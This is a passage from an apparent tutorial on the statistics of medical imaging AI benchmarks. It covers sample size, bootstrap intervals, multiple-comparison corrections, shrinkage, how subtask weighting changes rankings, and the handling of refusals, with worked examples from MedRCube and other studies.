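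The same reasoning shows how large a subtask has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the 5% level, a benchmark needs roughly

items = 7.84 × d ÷ gap²

where d is the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If d is 0.3, a gap of 10 points takes about 235 items, 5 points takes about 940, and a single point takes about 23,500. MedRCube is large enough to detect overall gaps of about 2 points, and its heart items are enough for gaps of 7 or 8.

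### The bootstrap and what to resample

The formula for sampling error is more complicated for macro-F1, balanced accuracy and equal-weight averages than for accuracy, but the bootstrap works for all of them. It draws a new test set of the same size from the existing items, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others drop out. It then recalculates the score, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For a gap between two models, it keeps both models' answers to each item together and recalculates the gap each time.

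Bootstrap resampling should follow the structure of the benchmark. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares four models on 100 items from each of four benchmarks, and its bootstrap resamples items separately within each benchmark before recalculating the equal-weight average. Anyone reporting an average over subtasks can resample items within each subtask in the same way.

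Resampling individual items treats each one as independent evidence, but one MedRCube image can supply several items, and a model that misreads the image may get all of them wrong. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026), which tests medical models before and after further training, resamples individual questions and lists repeated images among its limitations.

Suppose the 420 heart items came from 140 images, three items each, and a model's results on items from the same image had a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the score would grow by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6, and the half-width would rise from 4.8 points to 6.0. Drawing patients instead of items, and keeping all of a drawn patient's items together, accounts for this correlation. This requires patient identifiers, which many public datasets lack. Without them, drawing whole images is the next best choice.

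Resampling whole source datasets covers a broader kind of uncertainty. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) uses this method to check whether a result would hold on a different collection of similar datasets. A hospital has much the same question about its own scanners and patients. MMBU could support such a calculation because it has 410 datasets. MedRCube's heart score could not, because its items come from only four datasets, too few to give good evidence about a fifth under any resampling method. There are only 35 different ways to draw four datasets from four with replacement.

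Bootstrap draws also produce intervals for ranks. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a language benchmark with 4,861 items, lists the range of places that each system takes across the draws and treats the top systems as a group that the test can't separate. Rank intervals could also be useful for the top places in MedRCube. Lingshu-32B leads second place by 2.7 points, which is well outside the noise, but Lingshu-7B in second and Gemini-3-Pro in third are only half a point apart, and the uncertainty in that gap would be about 1.6 points if their answers were unrelated.

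### Many comparisons

At a 5% threshold, an average of one in 20 comparisons between equally good models will look significant by chance. MedRCube's 33 models form 528 pairs, and with 17 subtask results there are 8,976 possible comparisons. If all the models were equally good at every subtask, about 450 of these would still look significant.

The Holm-Bonferroni method keeps the chance of any false positive in a set of comparisons to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. That comparison and all later ones are treated as not statistically significant.

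GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 have established differences on only two of MedRCube's eight tasks, lesion location and disease diagnosis. If the models' answers are treated as unrelated, the p-values for these two tasks are far below 0.001 and survive any correction for multiple comparisons. Severity grading has the third-smallest p-value. Claude leads by 7.0 points on 568 items, with a p-value of 0.016, but this becomes 0.09 when multiplied by six to correct for multiple comparisons. The other five tasks have p-values of 0.4 or more.

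The correction depends on when severity grading was chosen for comparison. Someone who chose it before seeing any scores, because they need a model for that task, is making one comparison and can use the 0.016 as it stands. If they picked it out after reading the table, they have in effect made all eight comparisons and need to correct for them.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a small benchmark of 298 radiology questions in Chinese and English, 198 with an image and 100 without. They calculated Wilson intervals and ran Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two models, on each group of questions. Where it found a difference among the five, they compared all ten pairs with McNemar's test and applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction.

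| Modality | Questions | Lowest score | Highest score | Pairs that differ after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 71 | 66.2% (Yuanbao) | 88.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 3 of 10 |
| X-ray | 65 | 69.2% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 90.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 2 of 10 |
| MRI | 60 | 75.0% (GPT-5.2) | 91.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0 of 10 |
| Ultrasound | 53 | 67.9% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 90.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 2 of 10 |
| Nuclear medicine | 49 | 71.4% (Yuanbao) | 87.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0 of 10 |
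| All | 298 | 72.5% (Yuanbao, Llama 4 Maverick) | 89.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 4 of 10 |

Over all 298 questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than each of the other four models, which did not differ significantly from one another. Within single modalities, seven of 50 pairwise differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Within the six organ systems, two of 60 did, both on respiratory questions. In four of the other five systems, the models differed significantly on Cochran's test, but no pairwise difference was significant after correction.

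In the MRI row, Gemini 3 Pro got 55 of 60 questions right and GPT-5.2 got 45, but 60 questions may be too few to establish even a gap this large. The difference would be significant only if GPT-5.2 got none of the questions Gemini missed, a split of 10 to 0. If it got just one of them, the split would be 11 to 1, with a p-value of 0.006, or 0.06 after multiplying by ten.

Gemini 3 Pro most likely has a real lead on MRI, since it came first in all five modalities and its overall lead is solid, but 60 questions are too few to confirm it.

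Liu and colleagues make a similar mistake when they call each model's accuracy stable across modalities because the differences were not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 scored 86.2% on X-ray and 71.7% on ultrasound. The interval for that gap runs from about 0 to 29 points, so the model's accuracy could be the same on both or much worse on ultrasound.

### Small groups and shrinkage

In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on ClinMM-Bench, a set of 1,089 published case reports from eight specialties. Two language models graded each diagnosis as 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (completely right), and the score is the average grade. Many of the intervals extend above 1 because the scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 2, not accuracies. The width of the intervals is what matters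 for telling real differences between models from sampling noise.

| Specialty | Cases | GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 679 | 1.099 (1.043 to 1.155) | 0.998 (0.946 to 1.049) |
| Oncology | 114 | 1.162 (1.022 to 1.303) | 0.965 (0.851 to 1.079) |
| Nephrology | 29 | 0.966 (0.724 to 1.207) | 1.069 (0.828 to 1.310) |
| Internal medicine | 23 | 1.196 (0.870 to 1.522) | 1.065 (0.739 to 1.370) |

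GPT-5's interval for internal medicine covers a third of the scale and is nearly six times as wide as its interval for radiology. The two models' order reverses in nephrology, but 29 cases are too few to show that the reversal is real.

Comparing intervals by eye can also hide a real gap, so the right check is always the interval of the gap itself. The two radiology intervals overlap slightly, between 1.043 and 1.049. But even if the models' answers were unrelated, the interval for the 0.101 gap would run from about 0.03 to 0.18, so GPT-5's lead is probably real.

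ClinMM-Bench also contains an example of the bootstrap failing. Gemma-3-4B, a small general-purpose model, made no completely correct diagnosis in the 23 emergency cases. Its bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%, because resampling 23 zeros always gives 23 zeros. André and colleagues warn that such intervals are misleading. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 14%.

Small groups produce the most extreme results in both directions. The medical version of Gemma-3-4B beat the original by 0.241 in nephrology, its largest gain in any specialty, but the difference between the 27B versions of the same models was −0.017. In the comparison of Qwen3-VL-32B with its reasoning version, the largest loss was also in nephrology, at 0.224. Swings like these are expected in a group of 29 cases, though kidney disease might also be unusual in some way.

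Shrinkage corrects for it by pulling each group's score towards an average, and pulling small groups harder:

shrunken score = w × group's score + (1 − w) × average

w = true variance ÷ (true variance + sampling variance)

The true variance measures how much the model's real ability differs between groups. It is roughly the variance of the observed scores minus the average sampling variance. Suppose a model averages 53% and its scores on many cells of 22 items have a variance of 214 (a standard deviation of 14.6 points). The sampling variance of a score on 22 items is about 114, which leaves a true variance of 100. For each cell, w is then 100 ÷ 214 = 0.47, and a cell where the model got 17 of 22 right (77%) shrinks to 64%. With 420 items, w would be 0.94, and the same score would shrink only to 76%.

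Nearly all models do badly on MedRCube's breast items, so pulling a model's breast score towards its overall accuracy would inflate it. A better target is the model's overall accuracy adjusted for how much harder the subtask is across all models.

Shrunken scores are better guesses on average, but they can hide failures on small subtasks. A model that gets 0 of 22 right would get a shrunken score of 28%, even though it may be failing completely. The same formula would hardly change the zeros that Kale and Bajwa found, because each was based on 432 images. When a model does very badly on a small subtask that involves a dangerous condition, evaluators should collect more images and keep the raw count in the table next to the shrunken score.

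### How often published claims pass the check

Most papers don't test whether their reported improvements could be sampling noise. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 126 classification papers and 221 segmentation papers (segmentation is outlining structures in an image) from the 2023 MICCAI conference, a leading venue for medical image computing. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test.

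The review then estimated the probability that each paper's second-ranked method (B) was actually at least as good as its first-ranked method (A). For classification, the calculation sorts test images into the same four groups as the MedJev table. It starts with a flat prior, which treats every division of images among the groups as equally likely, and updates it with the paper's reported accuracies. This gives a range of plausible values for the share of images that only A gets right and the share that only B gets right. The probability of a false claim is the chance that B's share is at least as large as A's.

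Papers rarely report how often both methods are right on the same image, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it by running five models on 12 other medical imaging tasks. Both methods were right on a median of 67% of images. For segmentation, they instead used the correlation between two methods' scores on the same images.

Suppose a paper reports accuracies of 75% for method A and 74% for method B on 500 images, with both methods right on 67% of them. Then A alone is right on 40 images and B alone on 35. Since A leads by only five of the 75 images where exactly one method is right, there is a 28% chance that B is at least as good. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, the counts are 320 and 280, and the chance falls to about 5%.

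In a review of classification and segmentation papers, the median gap between the top two methods was 0.01 for both tasks. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. Establishing a gap of 0.01 would take at least eight times the median number of test images for classification (about 4,000) and ten times for segmentation (about 620). Segmentation needs fewer images because each one gets a graded score rather than being marked right or wrong.

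The 86% is the share of papers where the risk of a false claim exceeds one in 20, not the share of claims that are false. The risk can't exceed 50%, because the first-ranked method did score higher. The percentages are based on the 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers that reported enough detail, and on an assumed rate of agreement. Repeating the analysis with lower and higher rates did not change the conclusion.

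The standard is lenient in one respect, because it counts errors in only one direction. A claim can therefore pass with a two-sided p-value of almost 0.10. If the two models' answers were unrelated, Claude Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5.1 on heart items would pass with a one-sided p-value a little under 0.05.

### Convergence or hidden differences

If so many small gaps are noise, the leading models may be about equally good. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*. In their VALID study, ten commercial models from 2025 diagnosed 300 patients at a South African public hospital from notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports. Three language models calibrated against expert panels graded the answers from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and patient safety. The average scores differed by less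 than 15%, but the cost per case varied 50-fold. GPT-5 Mini scored within 5% of the best model and cost two cents a case.

Two models can be called equivalent if the confidence interval for the gap between their scores lies within a margin chosen in advance as too small to matter. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test set can miss a real one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 are equivalent in overall accuracy on MedRCube with a margin of two points, since their gap is 0.0 ± 1.6 points. On heart items, they fail the equivalence test with any margin below 12 points.

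To check whether two models with equal totals differ on the subtasks, one can divide the gap on each subtask by its standard error, square the results and add them up. If the models were equally good on every subtask, the sum would be close to the number of subtasks. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on MedRCube's eight tasks, it is about 122. This is a single test across all subtasks, so it avoids the problem of multiple comparisons.

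VALID's averages also hide some differences. Bassett and colleagues found that the ten models fall into groups that differ significantly. Their graders judged 29 of GPT-5.1's 288 answers a serious safety risk, against 51 of 291 for OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, a gap of 7.5 points with an interval of about 2 to 13. The two Claude models answered only about 65% of the cases because they accepted at most 100 images at a time, and the averages leave out unanswered cases. Scores on the 195 cases that every model answered were similar, so the omission didn't distort the ranking, but a hospital using either Claude model on similar cases would get no answer for about a third of its patients.

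Bassett and colleagues also measured how closely the models' scores agree case by case. The typical correlation was 0.59, which they take as a sign that the models are not interchangeable. This is plausible but unproven, because each model answered each case only once. A model's answers can vary between runs, so even two runs of the same model would not correlate perfectly. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.59 and 1 comes from differences between the models.

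The grading scale makes the models look closer than they are. The worst model's grade of 2.87 is 14% below the best model's 3.35. But the lowest possible grade is 1, and after subtracting that minimum from both grades, the difference is 20%. Calibration then raised all the grades towards the maximum of 5 and cut the gap between the best and worst models from 0.48 to 0.25.

An accident supplied the clearest evidence. The researchers at first gave the models radiology reports at such low resolution that nobody could read them, and they later repeated the test with readable ones. The scans themselves were available both times. Four of the models were almost exactly tied in the repeat:

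| Model | Average score, readable reports | Average score, unreadable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.28 | 2.90 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 3.10 |

The four models score within 0.03 of one another when the reports are readable, but differ by up to 0.27 when they aren't, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 on each score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores cover fewer cases than the others', but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly all the cases and still differ by 0.20 without readable reports. All four models probably took much of their diagnoses from a radiologist's written findings, so we can't infer much from their similar scores with reports about how well each one reads a scan.

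## Combining subtask results into one number

A benchmark with several subtasks needs a rule for turning their scores into a ranking. Most rules are weighted averages. Each subtask score s gets a weight w, the weights add up to 1, and

combined score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₖ × sₖ

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the subtask accuracies, with each subtask weighted by its share of the items. In MedRCube, disease diagnosis has a weight of 0.321 and view recognition 0.039. This eightfold difference probably has more to do with which public datasets exist than with how important each skill is.

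Pooling all items into one accuracy score has advantages. The score is easy to interpret as the chance that the model answers a randomly chosen benchmark item correctly, and anyone with the answers can check it by counting. It also has a smaller sampling error than most other averages, because no small group of items gets a large weight.

Weighting subtasks equally keeps the largest datasets from dominating the overall score. To score well, a model has to do reasonably well on every subtask, including those with few items. But noise in the small subtasks affects the score more, and someone has to decide how to define the subtasks.

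### MedRCube under different weights

The table recalculates the scores of MedRCube's top four models from the results that Bao and colleagues published.

| Weighting | Lingshu-32B | Lingshu-7B | Gemini-3-Pro | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,626 items (as published) | 62.55 | 59.86 | 59.35 | 58.14 |
| 6,626 items, without ROCOv2 | 65.65 | 63.25 | 61.08 | 60.97 |
| Equal weight per body region | 63.89 | 63.60 | 61.76 | 58.37 |
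| Equal weight per modality | 66.56 | 65.84 | 60.31 | 58.61 |
| Equal weight per task | 57.11 | 53.50 | 57.20 | 53.39 |
| Mean rank over the eight tasks, among 33 models | 6.5 | 11.0 | 7.25 | 9.5 |

Lingshu-32B leads Gemini-3-Pro by 3.2 points when all items count equally, but trails it by 0.09 points when the eight tasks count equally. The second gap is far too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The next table shows why the lead disappears.

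| Task | Lingshu-32B's lead over Gemini-3-Pro | Weight by items | Effect on the pooled total | Effect with equal weights (12.5% each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality recognition | +6.8 | 13.5% | +0.92 | +0.85 |
| View recognition | −17.7 | 3.9% | −0.69 | −2.21 |
| Protocol recognition | −0.9 | 9.2% | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Organ recognition | +0.5 | 14.0% | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Locating a lesion | +4.6 | 13.1% | +0.60 | +0.58 |
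| Disease diagnosis | +7.9 | 32.1% | +2.52 | +0.98 |
| Abnormality diagnosis | −1.6 | 6.7% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| Severity grading | −0.4 | 7.4% | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Total | | 100% | +3.2 | −0.09 |

Most of Lingshu-32B's published lead comes from disease diagnosis, and reweighting the subtasks cuts the weight of diagnosis by more than half. It also more than triples the weight of view recognition, where Gemini-3-Pro is the best of all 33 models. Neither weighting is wrong. Someone who cares mainly about diagnosis has good reason to prefer Lingshu-32B, which also leads on the pooled total.

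Weighting each body region equally shrinks Lingshu-32B's lead over Lingshu-7B from 2.7 points to 0.3. Lingshu-32B scores almost 10 points lower than Lingshu-7B on breast images, which make up 11% of the items with a body region but get 20% of the weight.

Equal weighting also depends on how the benchmark divides its subtasks. Averaging within each of MedRCube's three levels of tasks and then across the levels gives Lingshu-32B 58.24 and Gemini-3-Pro 58.04, which reverses their order again. If lesion location is left out because textual cues make its scores unreliable, the average of the other seven tasks is 58.90 for Gemini-3-Pro and 58.14 for Lingshu-32B.

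Even when subtasks have equal weights, those with larger differences between models' scores have more influence on the ranking. Models' scores differ far more on view recognition than on severity grading, so view recognition affects the ranking much more.

### Which items are in the total

Before weighting the subtasks, someone has to decide which items to include. For example, Bao and colleagues report one score for Lingshu-7B in their results table, which includes the 1,000 ROCOv2 items, and another in their text, which excludes them.

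Confusing the two figures can reverse a conclusion. On the same 6,626 items, Lingshu-32B scores 65.65% and Lingshu-7B scores 63.25%, but a reader who compares the 7B model's 63.25% from the text with the 32B model's 62.55% from the table would think the smaller model is better. Bao and colleagues also write that the best large models lead the best small ones by less than 2.5 points. For the medical models, this holds without ROCOv2 (2.40 points) but not with it (2.69).

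Dropping the ROCOv2 items also changes some comparisons between models. Lingshu-7B's lead over Gemini-3-Pro grows from 0.5 points to 2.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 goes from two correct answers ahead of GPT-5.1 to five behind. Giving each region or modality equal weight excludes the same 1,000 items, though the omission is easy to miss.

A collection's mix of images has a similar effect on overall accuracy. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial models on 2,000 images from ROCOv2. The set had 746 CT images, 515 X-rays, 326 ultrasound images and 306 MRI scans. The other 107 images were angiograms (pictures of blood vessels) and rarer types such as PET scans. A model that failed on all 107 would lose at most 5.35 percentage points of overall accuracy.

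In that study, letting the models reason before answering improved their image captions only for the four common modalities. An average over all 2,000 images mostly reflects those four, so it would show a benefit from reasoning even though reasoning didn't help with the rarer ones.

The mix of modalities also affects the overall score. More than half of MedRCube's items outside ROCOv2 are X-rays, and only 19% are CT images, on which the top models score higher. Weighting MedRCube's modality scores by the shares of the four modalities in the set used by Hong and colleagues would raise Lingshu-32B's overall score from 65.65% to 68.7%, with no change in its score on any modality.

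### Mean rank

A model's mean rank is the average of its ranks on the subtasks, so the lowest number is best. This is useful when subtasks have metrics that can't sensibly be averaged together, such as an accuracy and a distance in millimetres. Because a mean rank depends only on the order of the scores, it also keeps a subtask with widely spread scores from dominating.

Lingshu-32B has the best mean rank across MedRCube's eight tasks, followed by Gemini-3-Pro. Lingshu-7B is second by overall accuracy but eighth by mean rank. Its overall accuracy depends heavily on disease diagnosis, where it is nearly tied for first, but it ranks 18th to 20th on protocol recognition, abnormality diagnosis and severity grading. Qwen3-VL-32B, which leads no task but never ranks below 12th, rises from ninth by overall accuracy to a tie for third by mean rank.

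The disadvantage of mean rank is that ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. On modality recognition, Gemini-3-Pro is 6.8 points behind Lingshu-32B but 13 places lower, because 12 other models scored in between. On view recognition, Lingshu-32B is 17.7 points behind Gemini-3-Pro but only 10 places lower. If the benchmark had tested just these two models, each would have won four tasks and their mean ranks would have been equal. Lingshu-32B's better mean rank therefore depends on which other models Bao and colleagues chose to test.

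Competitions often add up ranks over many cases and criteria, so a criterion with more ranks counts for more in the total. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) describes a competition in which teams trained software to outline brain tumours, using data that stayed at separate hospitals. The organisers ranked the teams on every test case by two metrics for each of three tumour regions, giving six ranks per case. They also ranked how efficiently each method trained, and counted that rank three times per case because efficiency matters in this kind of training.

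Training efficiency thus supplied three of the nine ranks. A team that came first on all six accuracy ranks and tenth on efficiency would have 6 × 1 + 3 × 10 = 36 rank points per case, the same as a team that came fourth on everything (9 × 4 = 36). The organisers stated the factor of three for efficiency and gave a reason for it, so a reader who disagrees can see what to change.

A combined score can also give some skills extra weight by accident. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2024) warns against ranking schemes that include closely related metrics, such as two formulas for the overlap between outlines, because the second adds no information. An analysis of 138 image analysis competitions found that the organizers of three had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric. Similarly, a benchmark that lists nearly the same subtask under two names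 counts that skill twice.

### Win rate

A win rate is the share of comparisons that one model wins against another. If the comparisons are individual items, it adds little information beyond overall accuracy, because the share won minus the share lost equals the gap in accuracy. D'Cunha and colleagues found that the medical model MedGemma-4B did better than its general-purpose base model on 18.7% of closed classification questions and worse on 13.4%. OctoMed-7B did better than its own base on 15.5% and worse on 9.9%. MedGemma-4B won more often, but OctoMed-7B had a slightly larger net gain, 5.6 percentage points against 5.3.

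If the comparisons are subtasks, the win rate is easy to understand and no single subtask can dominate. But it may not produce a ranking at all. On MedRCube's eight tasks:

- Hulu-Med-32B beats Qwen3-VL-32B on six.
- Qwen3-VL-32B beats Claude Opus 4.5 on five.
- Claude Opus 4.5 beats Hulu-Med-32B on five.

Each of the three models beats one of the others on a majority of tasks and loses to the other, so these comparisons don't identify a best model. Averaging each model's wins over all its opponents ranks them, but the ranking, like the mean rank, depends on which opponents are in the table.

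### Weights by clinical use

The weights can also be based on the model's intended use. A subtask might be weighted by the share of cases in which it comes up, or by the harm an error would cause. The total then estimates something a user wants to know, such as how often the model would be right on a typical day.

Benchmark builders rarely have the figures needed to set clinical weights for subtasks, and the weights that suit an emergency department don't suit a breast clinic. A published total with clinical weights is useful only to users whose work matches those weights. Publishing the subtask scores is better because each clinic can then apply its own weights.

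Whoever chooses the weights should do so before seeing the scores, because afterwards they can often find reasonable-sounding weights that put a favoured model first.

### When no weights can change the order

If one model is at least as good as another on every subtask, no choice of weights can give it a lower combined score. The gap between the two combined scores is the sum of the models' score differences on the subtasks, each multiplied by that subtask's weight. Neither the differences nor the weights are negative, so the gap can't be negative either.

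If the other model is better on even one subtask, some weights reverse the order. Giving that subtask all the weight is enough.

Usually a much smaller change will do. Suppose that model A leads by L points under the original weights and model B leads by g points on one subtask. Shifting a fraction f of the total weight to that subtask, and scaling down the original weights to make room, changes A's lead to

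(1 − f) × L − f × g

which becomes negative once f is larger than L ÷ (L + g). For Lingshu-32B and Gemini-3-Pro, L is 3.20 and g on view recognition is 17.67, so f has to exceed 15.3%. View recognition would then have about 19% of the weight in all, instead of 3.9%.

Comparing models task by task is a quick way to judge how much a ranking depends on its weights. Lingshu-32B is better than 10 of the 32 other models on all eight MedRCube tasks, so no task weights can put any of those 10 ahead of it. Each of the other 22 would beat it under some weights, though those weights might be unreasonable.

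Claude Opus 5.5's first place on MMBU is more secure. D'Cunha and colleagues ran eight models on all eight combinations of task and format, and Opus 5.5 beats six of the other seven models on every combination. The remaining model, GPT-6 Astra, beats Opus 5.5 only on open object detection, with 0.296 against 0.243. Open detection would need about 43% of the total weight to put Astra first, if the other seven combinations were weighted equally.

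This check works only if the subtasks are at least as finely divided as the categories someone might weight. GPT-5.1 beats LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older general-purpose model, on all eight of MedRCube's tasks, so no weighting of tasks can reverse their order. But on MRI items GPT-5.1 scores 43.3% and LLaVA-v1.5-7B scores 60.1%, so a large enough weight on MRI would reverse it. To guarantee the order under any weighting of tasks, modalities and body regions, one model has to score at least as high as the other on every combination of task, modality and body region.

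### Skipped and refused items

The guarantee also requires that both models answer the same items. Suppose that model A answers everything and model B refuses most of the hard items, and that the scorer leaves refused items out (the numbers are invented):

| | Easy items (100) | Hard items (100) | Total, answered items only | Total, refusals count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 130 of 200 (65.0%) | 130 of 200 (65.0%) |
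| Model B | 85 of 100 (85%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 92 of 120 (76.7%) | 92 of 200 (46.0%) |

Model B is worse on both subtasks but still gets the higher total, because most of the items it answered were easy. Leaving out refusals weights the subtasks differently for each model, and B's weights favour the easy subtask.

Teams in competitions could improve their rankings by withholding their poorest results. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, found that 82% of competition tasks gave no information about how the organisers handled missing results. They also recalculated the rankings of 56 segmentation tasks from 2015 and found that a quarter of the 419 non-winning entries would have come first if their teams had submitted only their most plausible results. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have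 won by withholding its poorest cases.

A benchmark that reports accuracy can simply count a missing answer as wrong, as D'Cunha and colleagues do with answers their program cannot read. A scheme that ranks teams case by case can give last place to any team without a result. A missing result is harder to handle with a metric that has no worst possible value, such as a distance.

Scores for whole subtasks can be missing too. GPT-6.1 Sol came third of nine models on MMBU's hard set of open questions, but has no scores on the eight combinations of task and format. D'Cunha and colleagues leave its eight-part average blank. Filling the gap with an average of whatever scores exist would compare models on different questions.

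### Ranking schemes in image analysis competitions

Concern about ranking schemes in this field goes back largely to the same 2018 analysis, in which Maier-Hein and colleagues examined 150 biomedical image analysis competitions held up to the end of 2016, with 549 tasks. About 39% of the tasks had a final ranking. When a ranking used one metric, the organisers usually averaged each team's results over all cases and then ranked the teams. When it used several metrics, they combined them in 10 different ways, and some did not report their method.

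The recalculated 2015 tasks show that such choices can greatly affect rankings. Maier-Hein and colleagues compared averaging scores before ranking teams with ranking teams on each case before averaging, and the mean with the median. In some tasks, almost every team's rank changed. A small change to a metric could have an even larger effect. The Hausdorff distance measures the largest gap between a predicted outline and the true one, and a common variant ignores the largest 5% of distances. In one task, the team ranked last of ten on the original metric ranked first on the variant.

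Much of this instability comes from small test sets. The median task had only 20 test cases, and leaving out a single case could change the winner. A benchmark with thousands of items is less sensitive to individual cases, but its results depend just as much on the choice of weights, because adding items does not reduce that effect.

Maier-Hein and colleagues found that rankings were more robust when organisers used the mean instead of the median and ranked the teams after averaging. They also recommend publishing the complete design, including the ranking method, before a competition starts.

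A later competition suggests that a ranking over many tasks can still identify a good method. In *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* (Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), 19 teams outlined structures in ten datasets, including brain tumours, the liver and the prostate. Teams developed their methods on seven datasets, then had to apply the methods, without changing the design, to three datasets they had not seen before.

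The winner, nnU-Net, ranked between first and fourth on all thirteen structures in the first phase, and first overall in both phases. Most teams were far less consistent. Whale ranked anywhere from second to 18th on individual structures, so its eighth-place finish is a poor summary of its results. Lupin fell from fourth place in the first phase to tenth in the second.

The order below first place also depended on the scheme. In the second phase, Lupin's median overlap with the true outlines was 0.57, where 1 is perfect, slightly better than the medians of the teams in sixth and seventh place (0.56 and 0.55). nnU-Net had the best median in both phases, so the scheme did not affect who won. It then won 33 of 53 further segmentation tasks over the next two years. Antonelli and colleagues conclude that consistent results across many tasks are a good sign that a method will work on a new one.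 The evidence is strong for nnU-Net, but it comes from a single winner with an unusually clear lead.

### How much rankings move in practice

Several recent benchmarks report that their rankings barely change under different methods of calculation. *PathLang* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on microscope slides of tissue. A slide is too large for these models to process at once, so the study split each one into tiles and combined the tiles in five ways, from averaging the most relevant 1% to averaging all of them.

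The Spearman correlations between the five methods' rankings of the nine models were 0.88 to 0.97 for classifying slides and exactly 1 for questions that varied in length and style. The lowest was 0.633, for finding similar images. Patho-CLIP had the best average classification score under all five methods, while second place varied among three other models.

This is good evidence that the treatment of tiles does not determine the ranking, but it does not show how the subtask weights affect it. PathLang's results on individual datasets suggest that the weights matter more. KEEP is the most accurate model on two of the five datasets, Patho-CLIP on two and CONCH on one. On the dataset where CONCH is the most accurate, PathGen-CLIP has the best AUC and Patho-CLIP the best macro-F1.

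The datasets also differ greatly in size. One collection of prostate biopsies supplies 10,609 of the 13,079 slides, or 81%. Calculated from the accuracies that Cheng and colleagues published, the two ways of averaging give different winners:

| Weighting | KEEP | Patho-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per dataset | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| All slides pooled | 38.5% | 32.6% |

Each accuracy comes from the tile method that worked best for that model on that dataset, so all of them are somewhat inflated. The reversal happens because KEEP is much better on the prostate biopsies, while Patho-CLIP is much better on the smallest dataset, which has 237 slides of colon polyps.

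In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested the effect of weights directly, though in genomics rather than medical imaging. They compared 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. Weighting the categories equally, instead of letting categories with more tasks count for more, gave almost the same ranking (correlation 0.988). Rankings still varied sharply between categories, and one model with a middling overall rank came first in three.

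The results for MedRCube are much the same. Its published ranking of 33 models has a correlation of 0.97 with a ranking that weights every task equally. Much of this agreement comes from gaps between strong and weak models that are too large for any sensible weighting to close. Among the 14 models with an overall accuracy between 45% and 55%, the correlation falls to 0.84. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which fails almost completely at view recognition, drops seven places to 29th of 33, and a different model ranks first.

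## Checking a published claim against the subtask results

The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the successor to Google's small medical model MedGemma. Its abstract reports a 47% gain in macro-F1 on whole microscope slides of tissue. The results table lists a rise from 2.2 to 49.4, a gain of 47 points, but the metric is ROUGE-L, not macro-F1. ROUGE-L measures how many words the model's diagnosis shares, in the same order, with the pathologist's.

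The 9,614 test slides come from an internal collection, so nobody outside Google can rerun the test. Google also trained the model on about 336,000 slides and reports from that collection, and used ROUGE-L as the reward in one stage of training. General-purpose models such as Gemini 3 Pro (12.2) had no such training, and may score lower partly because their wording differs from that of these reports. The table has no breakdown by organ or diagnosis. The results still support a narrower claim, that the model's diagnoses overlap with the pathologists' wording about as much as those of the best earlier system (49.8).

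The same check works for most claims about benchmark results:

1. Find the number behind the claim, which is usually in a results table and not in the abstract.
2. Find out which items produced it, whether other people can get them, and whether the model could have trained on them.
3. Look up the weight of each subtask in the total.
4. Look up the metric and what it rewards.
5. Compare the score with its floor.
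6. Work out the interval for the gap between the models.
7. See whether the claim holds on every subtask, on most of them or on only one.

### Medical training makes a model better

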